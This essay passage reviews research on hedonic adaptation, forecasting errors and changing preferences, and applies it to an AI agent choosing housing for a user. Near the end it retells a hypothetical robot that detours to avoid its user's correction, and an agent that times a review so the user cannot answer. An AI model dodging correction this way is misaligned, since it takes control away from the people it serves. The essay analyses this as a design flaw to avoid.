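The American pattern looks like a clear case of adaptation. Stress, mental health and financial health also improved in the first year, but those gains then faded. Bohmann and colleagues cite an analysis of that trial by Miller and colleagues that rules out all but a very small improvement in mental health (at most 0.028 SD).

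The German figure of 0.38 SD combines gains in mental health (0.31 SD), purpose in life (0.25 SD) and life satisfaction (0.43 SD). The combined gain was 0.33 SD six months after the last payment and 0.36 SD after 18 months, which is half as long as the payments had lasted.

Satisfaction with income, however, did fade. Six months into the German trial, recipients were 0.68 SD more satisfied with their income than the control group. The difference had halved to 0.35 SD by the end of the payments, and 18 months later it was 0.13 SD, too small to distinguish from zero. Satisfaction with work barely changed for a year and a half, then rose by about 0.24 SD and mostly stayed there. An agent that asked recipients only about their income would have seen most of the benefit disappear, even though asking about the rest of their lives would have shown almost no decline.

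These results also fit poorly with the adaptation-level equations. If three years of extra money had raised the recipients' baseline, losing the money should have left them less satisfied than people who had never had it, just as the encyclopedia salesman felt worse on the Friday after his big Wednesday. Six months after the payments stopped, recipients were still slightly more satisfied with their income than the controls. They could have felt a letdown that passed before that survey. They also had extra savings to cushion the loss, having saved about €455 a month more than the controls, or roughly €16,000 over three years.

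Bohmann and colleagues suggest that these two similar programmes had different results mainly because of who controlled the money. The German recipients lived alone and could spend all of it on their own plans, while the American payments went to households with an average of three members. German recipients spent more on travel and leisure, saw their friends for an extra 1.3 hours a week and felt more in charge of their lives. They also gave away 7 to 8% of the money. But if sharing the money explained the American results, we would expect a small gain from the start. It is less clear why sharing would produce a gain in the first year that then disappears.

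Another possibility is that the American recipients had more urgent problems. 22% of them were single mothers, and only 58% had a job when the trial began, compared with 94% in Germany. Germany also has largely universal health insurance and a stronger safety net, so Germans may have been freer to spend the money on lasting improvements to their lives. This is plausible, but economists would normally expect an extra $1,000 to do more for people who have less, and Bohmann and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison shows the opposite.

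The Americans also worked less, and Bohmann and colleagues suggest that they therefore lost some of the structure, company and sense of purpose that jobs provide. This effect seems too small to explain much. If 4.1% of people leave the labour market and each loses half an SD of well-being, the average falls by only 0.02 SD. Recipients who kept working cut their hours by only an hour or two a week, which probably doesn't account for the rest.

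How people used the money might matter more. The Americans spent nearly all of it each month or used it to work less, whereas the Germans built up savings. Both results would make sense if people get used to spending more but not to feeling secure. Alternatively, the Germans may have saved because their lives were going better or because they had fewer bills to pay. Bohmann and colleagues also suggest that regular payments slow adaptation by reminding people that they are secure. This might explain why the German trial did better than the lotteries, but it can't explain why it did better than the American trial, which paid people just as regularly.

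The German trial had only 107 recipients, but chance probably doesn't explain why its results differ from the American ones. The 95% confidence interval for the German effect on mental health runs from about 0.16 to 0.45 SD, well above the American upper bound of 0.028 SD.

Bias is harder to rule out. More than two million people had signed up, and those in the control group knew they had missed out on €43,200. The control group's satisfaction with life fell slightly during the trial, which accounts for about a quarter of the 0.43 SD difference. About half the participants supported a universal basic income beforehand, so some recipients may have wanted to report that it worked. Bohmann and colleagues ran further analyses and think neither disappointment nor a wish to please explains the results. Their advance registration of the trial didn't list these well-being questions, but they had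 fixed the questions before choosing who would be paid.

The trials differed in household size, starting income, public services and several other ways, so comparing them can't establish which difference mattered. But their results make it risky for an agent considering a raise or a windfall to assume either that the benefit will vanish within a year or that it will last.

### Do gains fade faster than losses?

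If people adapt to improvements faster than to setbacks, an agent has reason to prioritize avoiding losses over pursuing gains. The Australian figures of two years for good events and four for bad ones seem to support faster adaptation to improvements, but they compare events like a wedding with events like the death of a child. A fair test would compare a gain and a loss of the same size.

In *Reference Point Adaptation*, Arkes, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2007) asked 138 finance students to imagine that they had bought a share at $30 and were delighted to see it reach $36 a month later. The students then said what price would make them just as happy this month, and their average answer was $40.24. Another 141 students imagined a fall from $30 to $24, and their answers for the price that would make them just as sad again averaged $21.49.

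The students' reference points, which play the role of the adaptation level here, can be worked out from these answers. If the same feeling requires the same distance from the reference point, then:

shift in reference point = new price − old price

The students' reference point moved up by $4.24 ($40.24 − $36) after a $6 gain and down by $2.51 ($24 − $21.49) after a $6 loss. They had adapted to about 71% of the gain and 42% of the loss.

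The difference between gains and losses persisted when students traded for real money, and it also appeared in other countries. In *A Cross-Cultural Study of Reference Point Adaptation* (2008), Arkes and colleagues found reference point shifts of $6.15 after a gain and $4.21 after a loss among students in China and Korea, compared with $3.63 and $2.56 among Americans. By this measure, the Asian students had adapted to the whole gain within a month.

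Arkes and colleagues suggest that people adjust their reference points partly to feel better. Moving the reference point up after a gain makes the next gain feel bigger, and leaving it in place after a loss softens the next loss, because feelings respond less to changes far from the reference point. When the students imagined selling the share and buying it back at the same price, their reference points moved further, by $5.84 after a gain and $3.07 after a loss. The sale seems to have helped them treat the earlier result as finished. If homes work similarly, the woman might get used to her new house faster once she has sold the old flat.

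Whether pains outlast pleasures depends partly on how much the comparison with a reference point contributes to the feeling. In *Asymmetric Hedonic Contrast*, Voichek and Novemsky found in eight studies with 4,999 people that such comparisons affect bad outcomes more than good ones. A small loss feels much milder next to a large one, while a small gain loses less of its appeal next to a large gain. They attribute the difference to people thinking more about reference points when they judge something bad. The difference disappeared when the researchers drew attention to the reference point.

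This can cancel the effect that Arkes and colleagues measured. Suppose, with invented weights, that comparison accounts for half the pleasure of a gain and 80% of the pain of a loss. If the reference point moves by 71% of the gain, about 35% of the pleasure fades. If it moves by 42% of the loss, about 34% of the pain fades. The two feelings fade by almost the same proportion, even though the reference point moves much further after the gain.

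Researchers haven't settled whether losses feel stronger than equal gains. *Reconciling Loss Aversion and Gain Seeking in Judged Emotions* describes experiments in which the pain of a loss was greater than the pleasure of an equal gain when people started from a pleasant point, but the pleasure was greater when they started from an unpleasant one.

Most of this evidence comes from small amounts of money and short periods, so it would be a mistake to base household decisions on it. It still matters for an agent that plans to experiment. If the woman rents a bigger house for a year and then goes back to her flat, she may be less satisfied with the flat than she was before, because returning to it could feel like a loss.

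### Averages and individuals

By 2006, Diener and colleagues had concluded from the panel results that treadmill theory needed five changes. They held that set points are mostly above neutral, that they differ between people, and that one person can have several. They also concluded that a set point can move and that people differ in how far they adapt to the same event. These last two changes depart furthest from the original theory.

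Luhmann and Intelisano report that over periods of up to several decades, most people's life satisfaction stays fairly level, but about 20% of people have a significant and lasting rise or fall. If researchers rank people by well-being and rank them again many years later, the correlation between the two rankings settles at about 0.30, compared with about 0.60 for personality traits.

Twin studies show that well-being is partly heritable, but even a highly heritable trait can change with circumstances. Height, for example, has increased in countries where children's diets improved. In 1996 Lykken and Tellegen estimated that genes account for 80% of the differences in the stable part of people's well-being, and wrote that perhaps "trying to be happier is as futile as trying to be taller". Their estimate leaves out everything that varies over time. When researchers include that variation, their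 estimates average between 30 and 40%.

An average can also hide very different reactions. Galatzer-Levy, Mazursky and colleagues (2011) followed people from four years before the birth of their first child to four years after. They looked for groups with distinct patterns and found that 84.2% of parents had no long-term change in life satisfaction. A minority did change, and averaging everyone together would have made this look like a slight effect on all parents.

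Early reactions give some clue to what will happen later. Mancini and colleagues note that people whose well-being fell most soon after a bereavement also took much longer to recover. *Individual differences in changes in subjective well-being* (Haehner, Kritzler and Luhmann, 2024) examines whether the characteristics of a negative event help explain why people's reactions differ. An agent therefore has reason to watch the first few months after a change closely, although well-being varies most then and a single score is least reliable.

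The agent could also look at how the woman reacted the last time something similar happened, though even this is not a fully dependable guide. Luhmann and Eid (2009), in *Does it Really Feel the Same?*, studied Germans who had been through the same event more than once. People were more satisfied at their second divorce than at their first, but their satisfaction fell further with repeated unemployment.

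## What falling satisfaction does and does not show about a person's values

The woman rated her life 8 in her first month in the new house and 7 a year later, and her agent has to decide whether to do anything about the drop. At least four things could explain it, and each calls for a different response.

| What happened | What the agent might observe | What it should do |
|---|---|---|
| The feeling faded, but she still values the house | She rarely thinks about the extra space, yet turns down a good offer for the house | Keep the house and stop looking for a better one |
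| She now wants something else | She agrees that the house does what she bought it for, but has a new reason to leave, such as her sister having a baby | Change the target |
| She was mistaken about the house | She hardly uses the study or the garden, and says she wouldn't have bought the place had she known | Keep the aim behind the purchase and find another way to meet it |
| She uses the scale differently | She says her life is at least as good as in that first month, yet gives it a lower number | Leave the house and her aims alone, and change how it asks |

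More than one of these can be true. She may have been wrong to expect the house to keep her satisfaction at an 8 and still have been right to buy it, if she bought it so that her mother could move in. Her mistaken forecast counts against the purchase only to the extent that she bought the house to feel more satisfied.

### Choosing, feeling and valuing

Economists usually infer how much people want something from what they choose. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, call this decision utility, the weight an outcome has in a person's decisions. They contrast it with experienced utility, which is how good or bad the outcome feels. In their example, a man with profound amnesia owns two toasters, and one gives him a painful shock whenever he takes out the toast. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is as likely to use one toaster as the other. The toasters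 have the same decision utility for him but very different experienced utility.

People with normal memories make subtler mistakes. Kahneman and colleagues describe an experiment with 682 colonoscopy patients. For a randomly chosen half, doctors left the instrument in place for about a minute after they had finished. The extra minute was uncomfortable, but for many patients it hurt less than what came just before, and the half who had it remembered the whole procedure as less unpleasant. If the agent asks the woman every January how her year in the house went, a good Christmas might likewise make her remember a year with many dull months as better than it was.

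Her considered values, the ones she would stand by after thinking the matter over with good information, are different again. *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility* (Loewenstein and Ubel, 2008) gives an example in which people's choices conflict with what they say they value. Researchers offered people a choice between two imaginary operations for colon cancer, each of which cures 80% of patients without complications. With the simpler operation, the other 20% die. With the alternative, 16% die and 4% survive with a complication, such as a colostomy (an opening in the abdomen through which the bowel empties into a bag). More than 90% of people prefer each complication to death, yet most choose the simpler operation. An agent that learned only from that choice would conclude that they would rather die than live with a complication, which nearly all of them deny.

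Considered values can also concern things that never affect a person's mood. Adler (2013) points out in *Happiness Surveys and Public Policy* that people have preferences about events outside their own minds. The woman may want her mother to be safe even on days when she doesn't think about her. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, which an AI system leaves out if it treats the preferences as basic. A satisfaction rating of 7 would be much less likely to mislead an agent that had recorded "more space, so that Mum can live here" than one that had recorded only "more space".

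People value parenthood even though it doesn't raise their average mood. Loewenstein and Ubel cite research in which people reported being happier shopping for groceries than spending time with their children, and marital satisfaction typically falls while couples have toddlers. Yet few parents conclude that they would be better off childless. Freedom is similar. A man who left prison ten years ago may feel nothing when he unlocks his own front door, but he would give up a great deal to avoid going back.

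A hedonist, who thinks that only feelings matter in the end, could reply that the surveys miss rare moments of intense joy, or that parents are rationalizing. Both are possible, but other choices are harder to explain this way. In a study that Loewenstein and Ubel describe, three quarters of participants would shorten a healthy life in at least one scenario to get better care in its final month. The median participant gave up 8.3 months to improve every aspect of that month. Someone who only added up good and bad moments would have to value that improvement more than eight months of ordinary life. Kahneman and colleagues offer their theory for cases where someone has already judged that experienced utility is a relevant standard, and they don't claim that feelings are all that matters.

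### How well people predict their feelings

People misjudge their future feelings often enough that the agent should seriously consider that the woman was mistaken. The Happier Lives Institute's review *Affective forecasting* (2022) concludes that people usually predict correctly whether something will feel good or bad but overestimate how strongly they will feel it. Wilson and Gilbert (2005), in *Affective forecasting*, give two causes. People focus on the event and forget how much else will be going on in their lives. They also fail to foresee how quickly they will make sense of what has happened, particularly when it is bad. In the studies Wilson and Gilbert review, university teachers overestimated how unhappy they would be five years after being refused tenure. Students overestimated how happy a desirable dormitory would make them and how unhappy an undesirable one would, which is about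 the closest finding in this research to the case of the woman's house.

People overestimate the pain of small losses too. In *Loss Aversion Is an Affective Forecasting Error* (2006), Kermer, Driver-Linn and colleagues gave 51 students $5 each, then tossed a coin to decide whether each student won another $5 or lost $3. The students expected losing $3 to affect them more than winning $5. The winners felt as happy as they had predicted, but the losers felt better than predicted. Many losers consoled themselves with the $2 they still had, which fewer had expected to do.

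The stakes were tiny and the money was a gift, so the same may not apply to losing a home. Kermer and colleagues accept that losses may sometimes hurt more than equal gains please, but they expect people to overestimate the hurt even then. A later review by Sokol-Hessner and Rutledge (2018) also reports that people's happiness after gains and losses is unrelated to how loss-averse their choices were.

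If the agent tries to find out whether the woman still values her house by asking how she would feel about losing it, she will probably exaggerate. Dread of the loss may also inflate her answer if the agent asks what she would give up to keep the house. The agent could check by asking whether she would move to this house at today's price if she still lived in the flat. If she wouldn't sell the house and would also buy it again, her attachment is unlikely to be only a fear of losing what she has.

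Outsiders can be wrong too, so the agent can't just rely on general knowledge about what makes people happy. In *How Effective Is (More) Money?*, Jaroszewicz, Hauser and colleagues (2024) ran a trial with 5,243 Americans, most of them living in poverty. Of these, 699 received a single payment of $2,000, 1,374 received $500 and 3,170 received neither. The researchers also asked 477 social scientists and policymakers, and 971 members of the public, to predict the results, and rewarded accurate predictions. Both groups expected the money to improve recipients' finances, psychological well-being, thinking and health, with average predictions between 0.16 and 0.65 SD.

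Over the next 15 weeks, Jaroszewicz and colleagues found no improvement on any of the four. Recipients scored 0.06 to 0.14 SD lower than the control group on finances, well-being and health. More people in the control group than in the cash group stopped answering the surveys, which may have made the cash look worse than it was. After several checks, though, the researchers think a meaningful benefit is very unlikely.

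The money doesn't seem to have harmed people in any practical way. Bank records suggest they spent it quickly, mostly on bills and other necessities. On factual questions, such as dollar amounts or how many days something had happened, recipients' answers were about the same as everyone else's. Their answers were more negative mainly on questions about how they felt about their lives. The explanation that best fits the data is that having some money made people think through everything they needed to pay for, and it wasn't enough. Those who got $2,000 said they needed $192 more for the next 30 days than the control group did.

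An agent that watched only the recipients' ratings would have concluded that paying their bills was a mistake. The trial took place during the pandemic, and because outsiders made the predictions, it doesn't show that the recipients would have misjudged their own reactions. But it is a clear case of people feeling worse after getting something they had good reason to want.

### Changed scales and noisy answers

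A person's rating can also change because the points on the scale have come to mean something different to them, which Fabian (2021) calls scale norming in *Scale Norming Undermines the Use of Life Satisfaction Scale Data*. In adaptation, the person's satisfaction itself returns towards its old level, whereas scale norming changes only the number they give it, much as a teacher who becomes stricter gives the same essay a lower grade.

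Fabian gives the example of Tongans who apply to move to New Zealand, which awards some visas by lottery. Researchers asked both winners and losers to place themselves on a ten-step ladder from poor to rich. The winners, who had moved and typically earned more, put themselves no higher than the losers. But they also said they were 0.75 of a step higher than when they had lived in Tonga. Living among richer people had apparently changed what the steps meant to them.

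Fabian looked for scale norming in life satisfaction by asking 278 master's students and 1,050 other people in Australia to draw a line showing their satisfaction over the past ten years. They also rated their satisfaction now and ten years ago from 1 to 10. For 180 people, or 13.6%, the line and the ratings didn't match. Some drew a long climb but gave the same number for both dates, and others drew a climb but gave a lower number for today. Bad memory should distort the line and the ratings alike, so it doesn't easily explain the mismatch. Fabian accepts that this isn't proof, since some people may have been careless or may need a huge improvement before they move up a point. The figure also depends heavily on what counts as a mismatch. Only 1.5% drew a very large change but reported no change in their ratings.

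The agent can easily check for this by asking her whether life is better or worse than a year ago. It could also have her rate the same few imaginary lives every January. If she gives an unchanged imaginary life a lower score than last year, her scale has probably moved. Researchers use ratings of imaginary lives to correct for differences in how people in different countries use the scale. In one ten-country study that Fabian cites, Denmark fell from first place to fifth after this correction.

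But did her satisfaction fall at all? Fabian reports that when people answer a life satisfaction question twice, between a day and two weeks apart, their two answers have a correlation of only 0.5 to 0.7. If r is that correlation and SD is the spread of ratings across people, then the typical difference between two answers from the same person is:

SD × √(2 × (1 − r))

The ratings in Fabian's surveys had a standard deviation of about 2 points. If the correlation between ratings taken two weeks apart is 0.6, a person's two ratings typically differ by 1.8 points, even though little can have changed in a fortnight. This estimate is rough because the numbers come from different surveys, but the woman's drop from 8 to 7 is well below 1.8 points. If the errors in her answers are independent, averaging twelve ratings from each year would reduce the typical difference to about 0.5 points, and a one-point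 fall would then be evidence of a real change.

Choices are noisy as well. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked people which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions over up to two weeks, answers to these pairs changed 6 to 20% of the time on average, depending on the pair. Some of these changes may have happened within a single session.

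Keswani and colleagues don't think the changes in people's answers were merely random, because people changed their answers more often when they found the choice difficult. Some participants came to rely on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. They could have been working out what mattered to them, in which case an AI should follow the change, or getting tired, in which case it arguably shouldn't. It's impossible to tell which from a record of choices alone, so Keswani and colleagues recommend asking people for their reasons too.

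If the woman prefers a flat near her sister in March and the house again in April, the agent can let her spend a few more months in either home without doing her much harm, because people waver most when the options seem about equally good. Selling the house in March could harm her far more than waiting would.

### Whose rating of a disability should count?

People with serious health conditions often rate their lives higher than healthy people expect. Loewenstein and Ubel looked for errors in these ratings and found little. They telephoned people with Parkinson's disease and told a random half that the call came from their clinic, and the rest that it came from university researchers surveying the area. Both groups reported the same life satisfaction, so the patients don't seem to have been inflating their ratings for the clinic. In another study, people with and without diabetes or emphysema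 rated 26 other circumstances, from dandruff to quadriplegia. Both groups used the scale in the same way, so differences in how they used it don't explain why patients rated their own condition as less bad than people without it did. Dialysis patients who reported their mood at random moments for a week also differed only slightly from healthy people.

Yet many patients would sacrifice a lot to be healthy. Loewenstein and Ubel asked colostomy patients, whose moods were similar to other people's, to imagine that they had 120 months to live. The median patient said they would give up 18 of those months to have normal bowel function for the rest. In earlier research, many dialysis patients said they would give up more than half their remaining years for working kidneys.

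One objection is that the patients may have overestimated how much happier a cure would make them. Loewenstein and Ubel tested a related idea on people who were imagining a disability. Thinking about how their own past emotions had faded led people to expect a better quality of life with paraplegia or an amputated leg. But the exercise had no significant effect on how much life they would give up, or what risk of death they would accept, to avoid a disability. They seem to have cared about something besides mood, such as what they would be able to do. This weakens the objection but doesn't rule it out for the patients.

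The choice of rater has large consequences when a health service decides what to pay for. Loewenstein and Ubel report that British decisions about new drugs draw on the general public's answers. If 1 stands for a year in full health, the colostomy patients' median answer makes a year with a colostomy worth 102/120, or 0.85. Suppose that members of the public, who have never had one, put it at 0.6:

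| | Patients' value (0.85) | Public's value (0.6, invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Curing the condition for ten years | 1.5 healthy years | 4 healthy years |
| Saving the life of someone who will have the condition for ten years | 8.5 healthy years | 6 healthy years |

Using the public's rating of life with a colostomy makes cures look more worthwhile but treats the lives of people with colostomies as less worth saving. Using the patients' rating does the opposite. Changing who does the rating can't avoid this tradeoff, because the same number is used to measure both how bad the condition is and how good life with it is.

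Some philosophers object to discounting what disabled people report about their own lives. Elizabeth Barnes has argued that anyone who dismisses their satisfaction as mere adaptation is assuming that disability is bad for them, which is the point in dispute. Others add that people partly want to escape stairs, prejudiced employers and other people's pity. These are strong replies to outsiders who think they know better, but they don't show that everyone adapts. The panel studies found lasting falls in life satisfaction after disability.

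Loewenstein and Ubel propose telling people accurately what life with a condition feels like and then asking what they would choose, without requiring them to choose whatever feels best. That seems right for public decisions, although they admit that nobody has found a way to make a healthy person appreciate what it's like to have adapted to a colostomy.

An agent with one user has an easier job, because it doesn't need a measure of satisfaction that works for everyone. If its user is a woman who uses a wheelchair and rates her life 8 out of 10, the agent should believe her, however bad her situation looks to others. But it can't tell from her rating whether she wants a ramp or an operation, so it has to ask.

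### When people want little

Fabian retells the case of a man in the early stages of chemotherapy. When an interviewer asked whether he was limited in his hobbies, he answered "quite a bit", because gardening had become very difficult. Four weeks later he could no longer garden at all, but he had taken up reading and said he was limited only "a little". He may have discovered that he enjoys reading as much as gardening, or he may have stopped wanting what he couldn't have.

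In the second case he would have an adaptive preference, one formed by adjusting to limited options. The political theorist Jon Elster made the idea well known in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster found such preferences suspect because people don't notice themselves adjusting. He thought better of people who deliberately train themselves to want less.

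The economist Amartya Sen argues that people who have had very little all their lives may learn to take pleasure in small mercies, so a government that measured only satisfaction would underestimate how deprived they are. He discusses a health survey taken near Calcutta the year after the Bengal famine of 1943, in which widowers were far more likely than widows to say that their health was poor, although widows were a particularly deprived group. Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum therefore judge how people are doing partly by their capabilities, meaning what they are really able to do and be, such as being well nourished or moving about freely. Nussbaum drew up a list of capabilities that every society should secure for its citizens, whether or not they complain about lacking them.

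Critics call this paternalism. Somebody has to decide which preferences come from deprivation, and that person is usually richer and more powerful than the people being judged. The philosopher Uma Narayan argues that many women who follow restrictive customs fully understand what they are giving up and have struck the best bargain open to them. Besides, everyone's wants adjust to what is possible; few people, for example, are bitter about being unable to fly. If adjustment alone disqualified a preference, an AI agent would have to ignore most of what its user wants.

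Nussbaum replies that a society should guarantee the option and leave people free to decline it. Someone with plenty of food may still choose to fast. This answers much of the charge, because nobody has to live as the list recommends, but somebody still has to write the list and decide who pays.

An agent could apply this idea by making an option available before it concludes that its user doesn't want it. Suppose a man has lived for years in a cold flat and says that heating doesn't matter to him. The agent shouldn't treat his contentment as proof that it is serving him well, since it could produce the same contentment by lowering his expectations. It could find a grant that covers a month of heating and ask whether he would like to try it. If he is still indifferent after the month, the agent should accept that heating doesn't matter to him.

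If he wants to keep the heating, that is weaker evidence than it looks. Giving it up could feel like a loss, as leaving a bigger house after a trial year could, even if he was right that he could live happily without heating. The agent would learn more by asking what the warmth let him do. If he says he invited friends round for the first time in years, that is a reason to want the heating that will still hold once he stops noticing the warmth.

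## The argument for satisfying values step by step

Letting a man try a month of heating before deciding whether he wants it is a small instance of a more general policy. The agent acts, looks at what happened, asks, and only then commits to more. The case for running ten years of someone's life this way goes roughly as follows:

1. What an outcome is worth to a person can change once she has it.
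2. Neither she nor the AI can predict this change well.
3. A target fixed at the start will therefore drift away from what serves her.
4. Checking and revising the target costs less than letting it drift.

The AI should therefore act in steps. This argument is a reconstruction and doesn't come from any one author, though researchers have defended parts of it, often for reasons that have little to do with happiness.

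### Renting before buying

In an example with invented numbers, the agent has to find the woman a home for the next ten years. A small house would be worth 7 points a year to her. A large one would be worth 10 in the first year. After that, there is an equal chance that she goes on enjoying it, and it is worth 10 a year, or that she comes to find it a burden, and it is worth 2.

| Policy | Total if the large house stays good | Total if it turns bad | Average |
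|---|---|---|---|
| Small house from the start | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Large house from the start | 100 | 28 | 64 |
| Rent the large house for a year, then decide | 100 | 73 | 86.5 |

An agent that has to decide once should choose the small house, which scores 70 points to the large one's 64. Renting the large house for a year and then deciding scores 86.5, before subtracting anything for moving. The resident moves back half the time, so the 16.5-point advantage disappears only if moving back lowers her total by at least 33 points, which is nearly what she gets from five years in the small house.

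Most of that advantage comes from finding out how the large house will turn out. If the agent knew this at the start and still had to pick one home for the whole decade, the average would be 85. The other 1.5 points come from the good first year she gets even if the house later turns bad.

Fading pleasure is therefore a reason to keep checking only if nobody knows in advance how far it will fade. If everyone knew that the large house would drop to 2, the agent could plan the whole decade at the start and never ask her anything.

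In this example, however, the first year is worth 10 in either case, so a happy first year is no evidence about the other nine. The agent should keep the large house only if the chance that it stays good is above 62.5%, and after that year the chance is still 50%. The average of 86.5 is correct only if the agent learns from some other source, by the time the lease ends, whether the house will stay good. If this only becomes clear after two years, the average falls to 84, and each further year of waiting lowers it by another 2.5. These losses are fairly small, so the agent would do better to extend the lease than to guess.

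Real trials of housing could easily mislead in this way. Galiani, Gertler and Undurraga (2018), in *The Half-Life of Happiness*, report on a field experiment in several countries that gave extremely poor slum dwellers better housing. After 16 months, the recipients' sense of their own well-being had improved substantially. About eight months later, 60% of the gain had gone. A one-year trial would have ended while everything still looked fine. (They also forecast that the whole gain would disappear after 28 months, but that is an extrapolation from a model.)

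*Housing as a social determinant of health and wellbeing* reports that low-income tenants who had a good experience of a new tenancy tended to describe improvements in health and well-being that lasted or even grew over the first year. The study treats this as some reason to doubt that people adapt to housing, but notes that longer-term data might look different. A year is probably too short to tell, since the fading among the slum dwellers showed up late.

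German home buyers adapted sooner. In *Does the Dream of Home Ownership Rest Upon Biased Beliefs?*, Odermatt and Stutzer (2022) followed 839 tenants who moved into a home they had bought and gave the purchase as their main reason for moving. On a scale from 0 to 10, their life satisfaction in the first four months was 0.42 points higher than it had been four or more years before the move. The gain was 0.23 points over the rest of the first year and 0.14 after five to six years.

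Buyers who had been in their homes for five to twelve months still overestimated how satisfied they would be in five years, by 0.20 points, even though they had already experienced most of the fading. When the woman's lease ends, the agent should probably give more weight to how her ratings have changed than to how she expects to feel in five years.

### Uneven fading and better forecasts

The home buyers kept about a third of their initial gain, but gains from other goods may fade more or less. *People do not adapt* (Kaiser, 2020) found no evidence of adaptation to income in German data from 1984 to 2015 or British data from 1996 to 2017, although the American cash trial looked like a clear case of it. The panel studies showed that people also differ in how much they adapt.

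The argument for satisfying values step by step depends on this unevenness. If the hedonic treadmill were real and her satisfaction with every house settled at 7, the agent would learn nothing from a trial year. It could learn all it needed from her first month in the house if satisfaction never faded. Trials are worthwhile when some goods keep satisfying people, others don't, and nobody can predict which will.

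An AI may eventually be able to predict how a choice will turn out, however. The home buyers' forecasts were too high on average, and an agent that knew only the average curve would have done better. It could also be more sceptical of forecasts from users who put a high value on things like income and possessions, since the errors came mainly from buyers like them. In the house example, suppose the agent could predict with 90% accuracy how the large house would turn out. Deciding once from that forecast would give 81.4, so renting first in every case would be only about 5 points better, and a moving cost of just over 10 would cancel the difference.

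The agent can learn less from the woman in advance. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) addresses the problem that people "cannot fully articulate their preferences" to an AI agent acting for them. It compares two ways of telling an agent what someone wants in a series of lottery choices, a prompt the person writes and the person's own past choices. Past choices are a natural guide for lotteries because the next lottery is much like the last. But a woman who has always lived in flats has no past choices about large houses, and she cannot say in a prompt how she will feel about one in year six. For that decision, the agent can learn from other people or let her try living in one.

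### A fixed objective that expects to learn

If nobody can predict how the house will turn out, whether a fixed target stops matching what serves her depends on what the developers fix. Keswani and colleagues point out that applied alignment methods often rely on static snapshots of what people prefer. "Get her more space" is a snapshot, and it can go out of date. "Get her whatever her later experience and answers show to be good for her" might never need to change, although an agent pursuing it would keep changing its plans.

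Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, illustrates the difference with a numerical example. A robot has to deliver a parcel and assigns a 60% probability to its user wanting it at home and 40% to his wanting it at the office. Delivering it to the right place is worth 1, and delivering it to the wrong place is worth 0. One route to his home passes the restaurant where he is having lunch, so he could see the robot and correct it.

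Suppose the robot always maximizes its current best guess about what he wants, and replaces the guess when he corrects it. It currently guesses that home is worth 1 and the office 0. If it passes the restaurant, there is a 40% chance that he redirects it to the office, so its expected reward drops to 0.6. The robot should therefore take any detour that avoids him and reduces its reward by less than 0.4.

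Suppose instead that the robot has a fixed objective: to satisfy whatever he turns out to want, judged on all the evidence it will ever have, including what he says at lunch. It has a 60% chance of being right without asking him, and it will certainly be right if it stops at the restaurant to ask him. The robot should therefore be willing to give up the same 0.4 to meet him.

So the agent that keeps replacing its target has a reason to avoid correction, while the agent with the permanent objective has a reason to ask the user. If the first agent's current target was "more space", it might schedule the woman's January review for a week when she was too busy to answer. Arbital describes another fix, in which the robot learns people's preferences about the process as well as the outcome. Nearly anyone would say that a robot shouldn't dodge its user, and the robot can treat that as an instruction.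 This fix is easier to adapt to robots with limited computing power because they don't need to work out probabilities for everything the user might want.

This reply seriously weakens the claim that fixed targets drift, but it leaves the case against one-shot value satisfaction mostly intact, since an agent with such an objective would ask again whenever the answer was worth more than the trouble of asking. The dispute over "fixed or changing" is then partly about whether the terms describe the agent's objective or its year-to-year aims, because the objective can stay the same while all of those aims are open to revision.

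A fixed objective can account for only some changes in preference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish several ways in which preferences change, including adaptation, drift, learning, reflection and deliberate effort, such as practising an art to appreciate it better. When someone is learning what she likes, an AI can treat her true preferences as fixed but unknown, and each answer she gives helps to uncover them. But if she takes up the cello at fifty and starts to care more about a quiet room than a garden, she may have had no hidden love of quiet rooms at forty-five for the AI to discover. In that case, her preferences changed without her correcting a mistake or becoming better informed. A fixed objective then needs a rule for whether her earlier or later preferences count, and evidence about her can't supply that rule.

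### What a trial costs

The harm that is easiest to overlook comes when a trial ends. In the adaptation-level equations, the total pleasure from a gain is its size divided by the rate of adaptation. Suppose people adapt to gains at a rate of 0.5 and to losses at 0.25. A gain of 10 then gives the woman 20 points of pleasure. If the agent takes it away after she has fully adapted to it, the loss gives her 40 points of displeasure, and she ends up 20 points worse off than if the agent had left her alone.

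A shorter trial does less harm, because her baseline has had less time to rise:

| Length of trial | Pleasure during the trial | Letdown afterwards | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10 | 20 | −10 |
| 2 years | 15 | 30 | −15 |
| 3 years | 17.5 | 35 | −17.5 |
| Until she has fully adapted | 20 | 40 | −20 |

This is in tension with the lesson of the slum experiment. A trial has to be long enough to show whether the benefit lasts, but the longer it runs, the more she has to lose when it ends.

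In the house example, the letdown isn't large enough to matter much. The large house is only 3 points better than the small one in the first year, so at these rates she would lose about 6 points by going back after a year, well short of 33. She might not feel even that loss if the house has become a burden. The danger is greater when the house is still good for her and only the pleasure has faded. An agent that mistakes her second 7 for a failed trial would move her back to the flat, and she would feel the full drop.

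The evidence is mixed on whether people adapt to losses half as fast as they adapt to gains. The finance students' reference points moved by 71% of a gain and 42% of a loss, a slightly smaller gap than that. Hovi and Laamanen, in *Adaptation and loss aversion in the relationship between GDP and subjective well-being*, found a larger gap when they compared countries over time. The effects of rises in national income became statistically insignificant in the long run, while the effects of falls stayed large. But falling national income often brings unemployment and cuts to services, which give people reasons to be unhappy besides the comparison with last year. And six months after the German cash payments stopped, the recipients showed no sign of a letdown. An agent should expect the end of a trial to hurt somewhat, but it can't be very confident about how much.

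It might reduce the risk by telling her in advance when the trial ends, or by choosing trials that don't give her much to get used to. By staying in a borrowed house for two weeks, she could answer some of her questions about the commute and the stairs, but she would learn almost nothing about whether the pleasure lasts.

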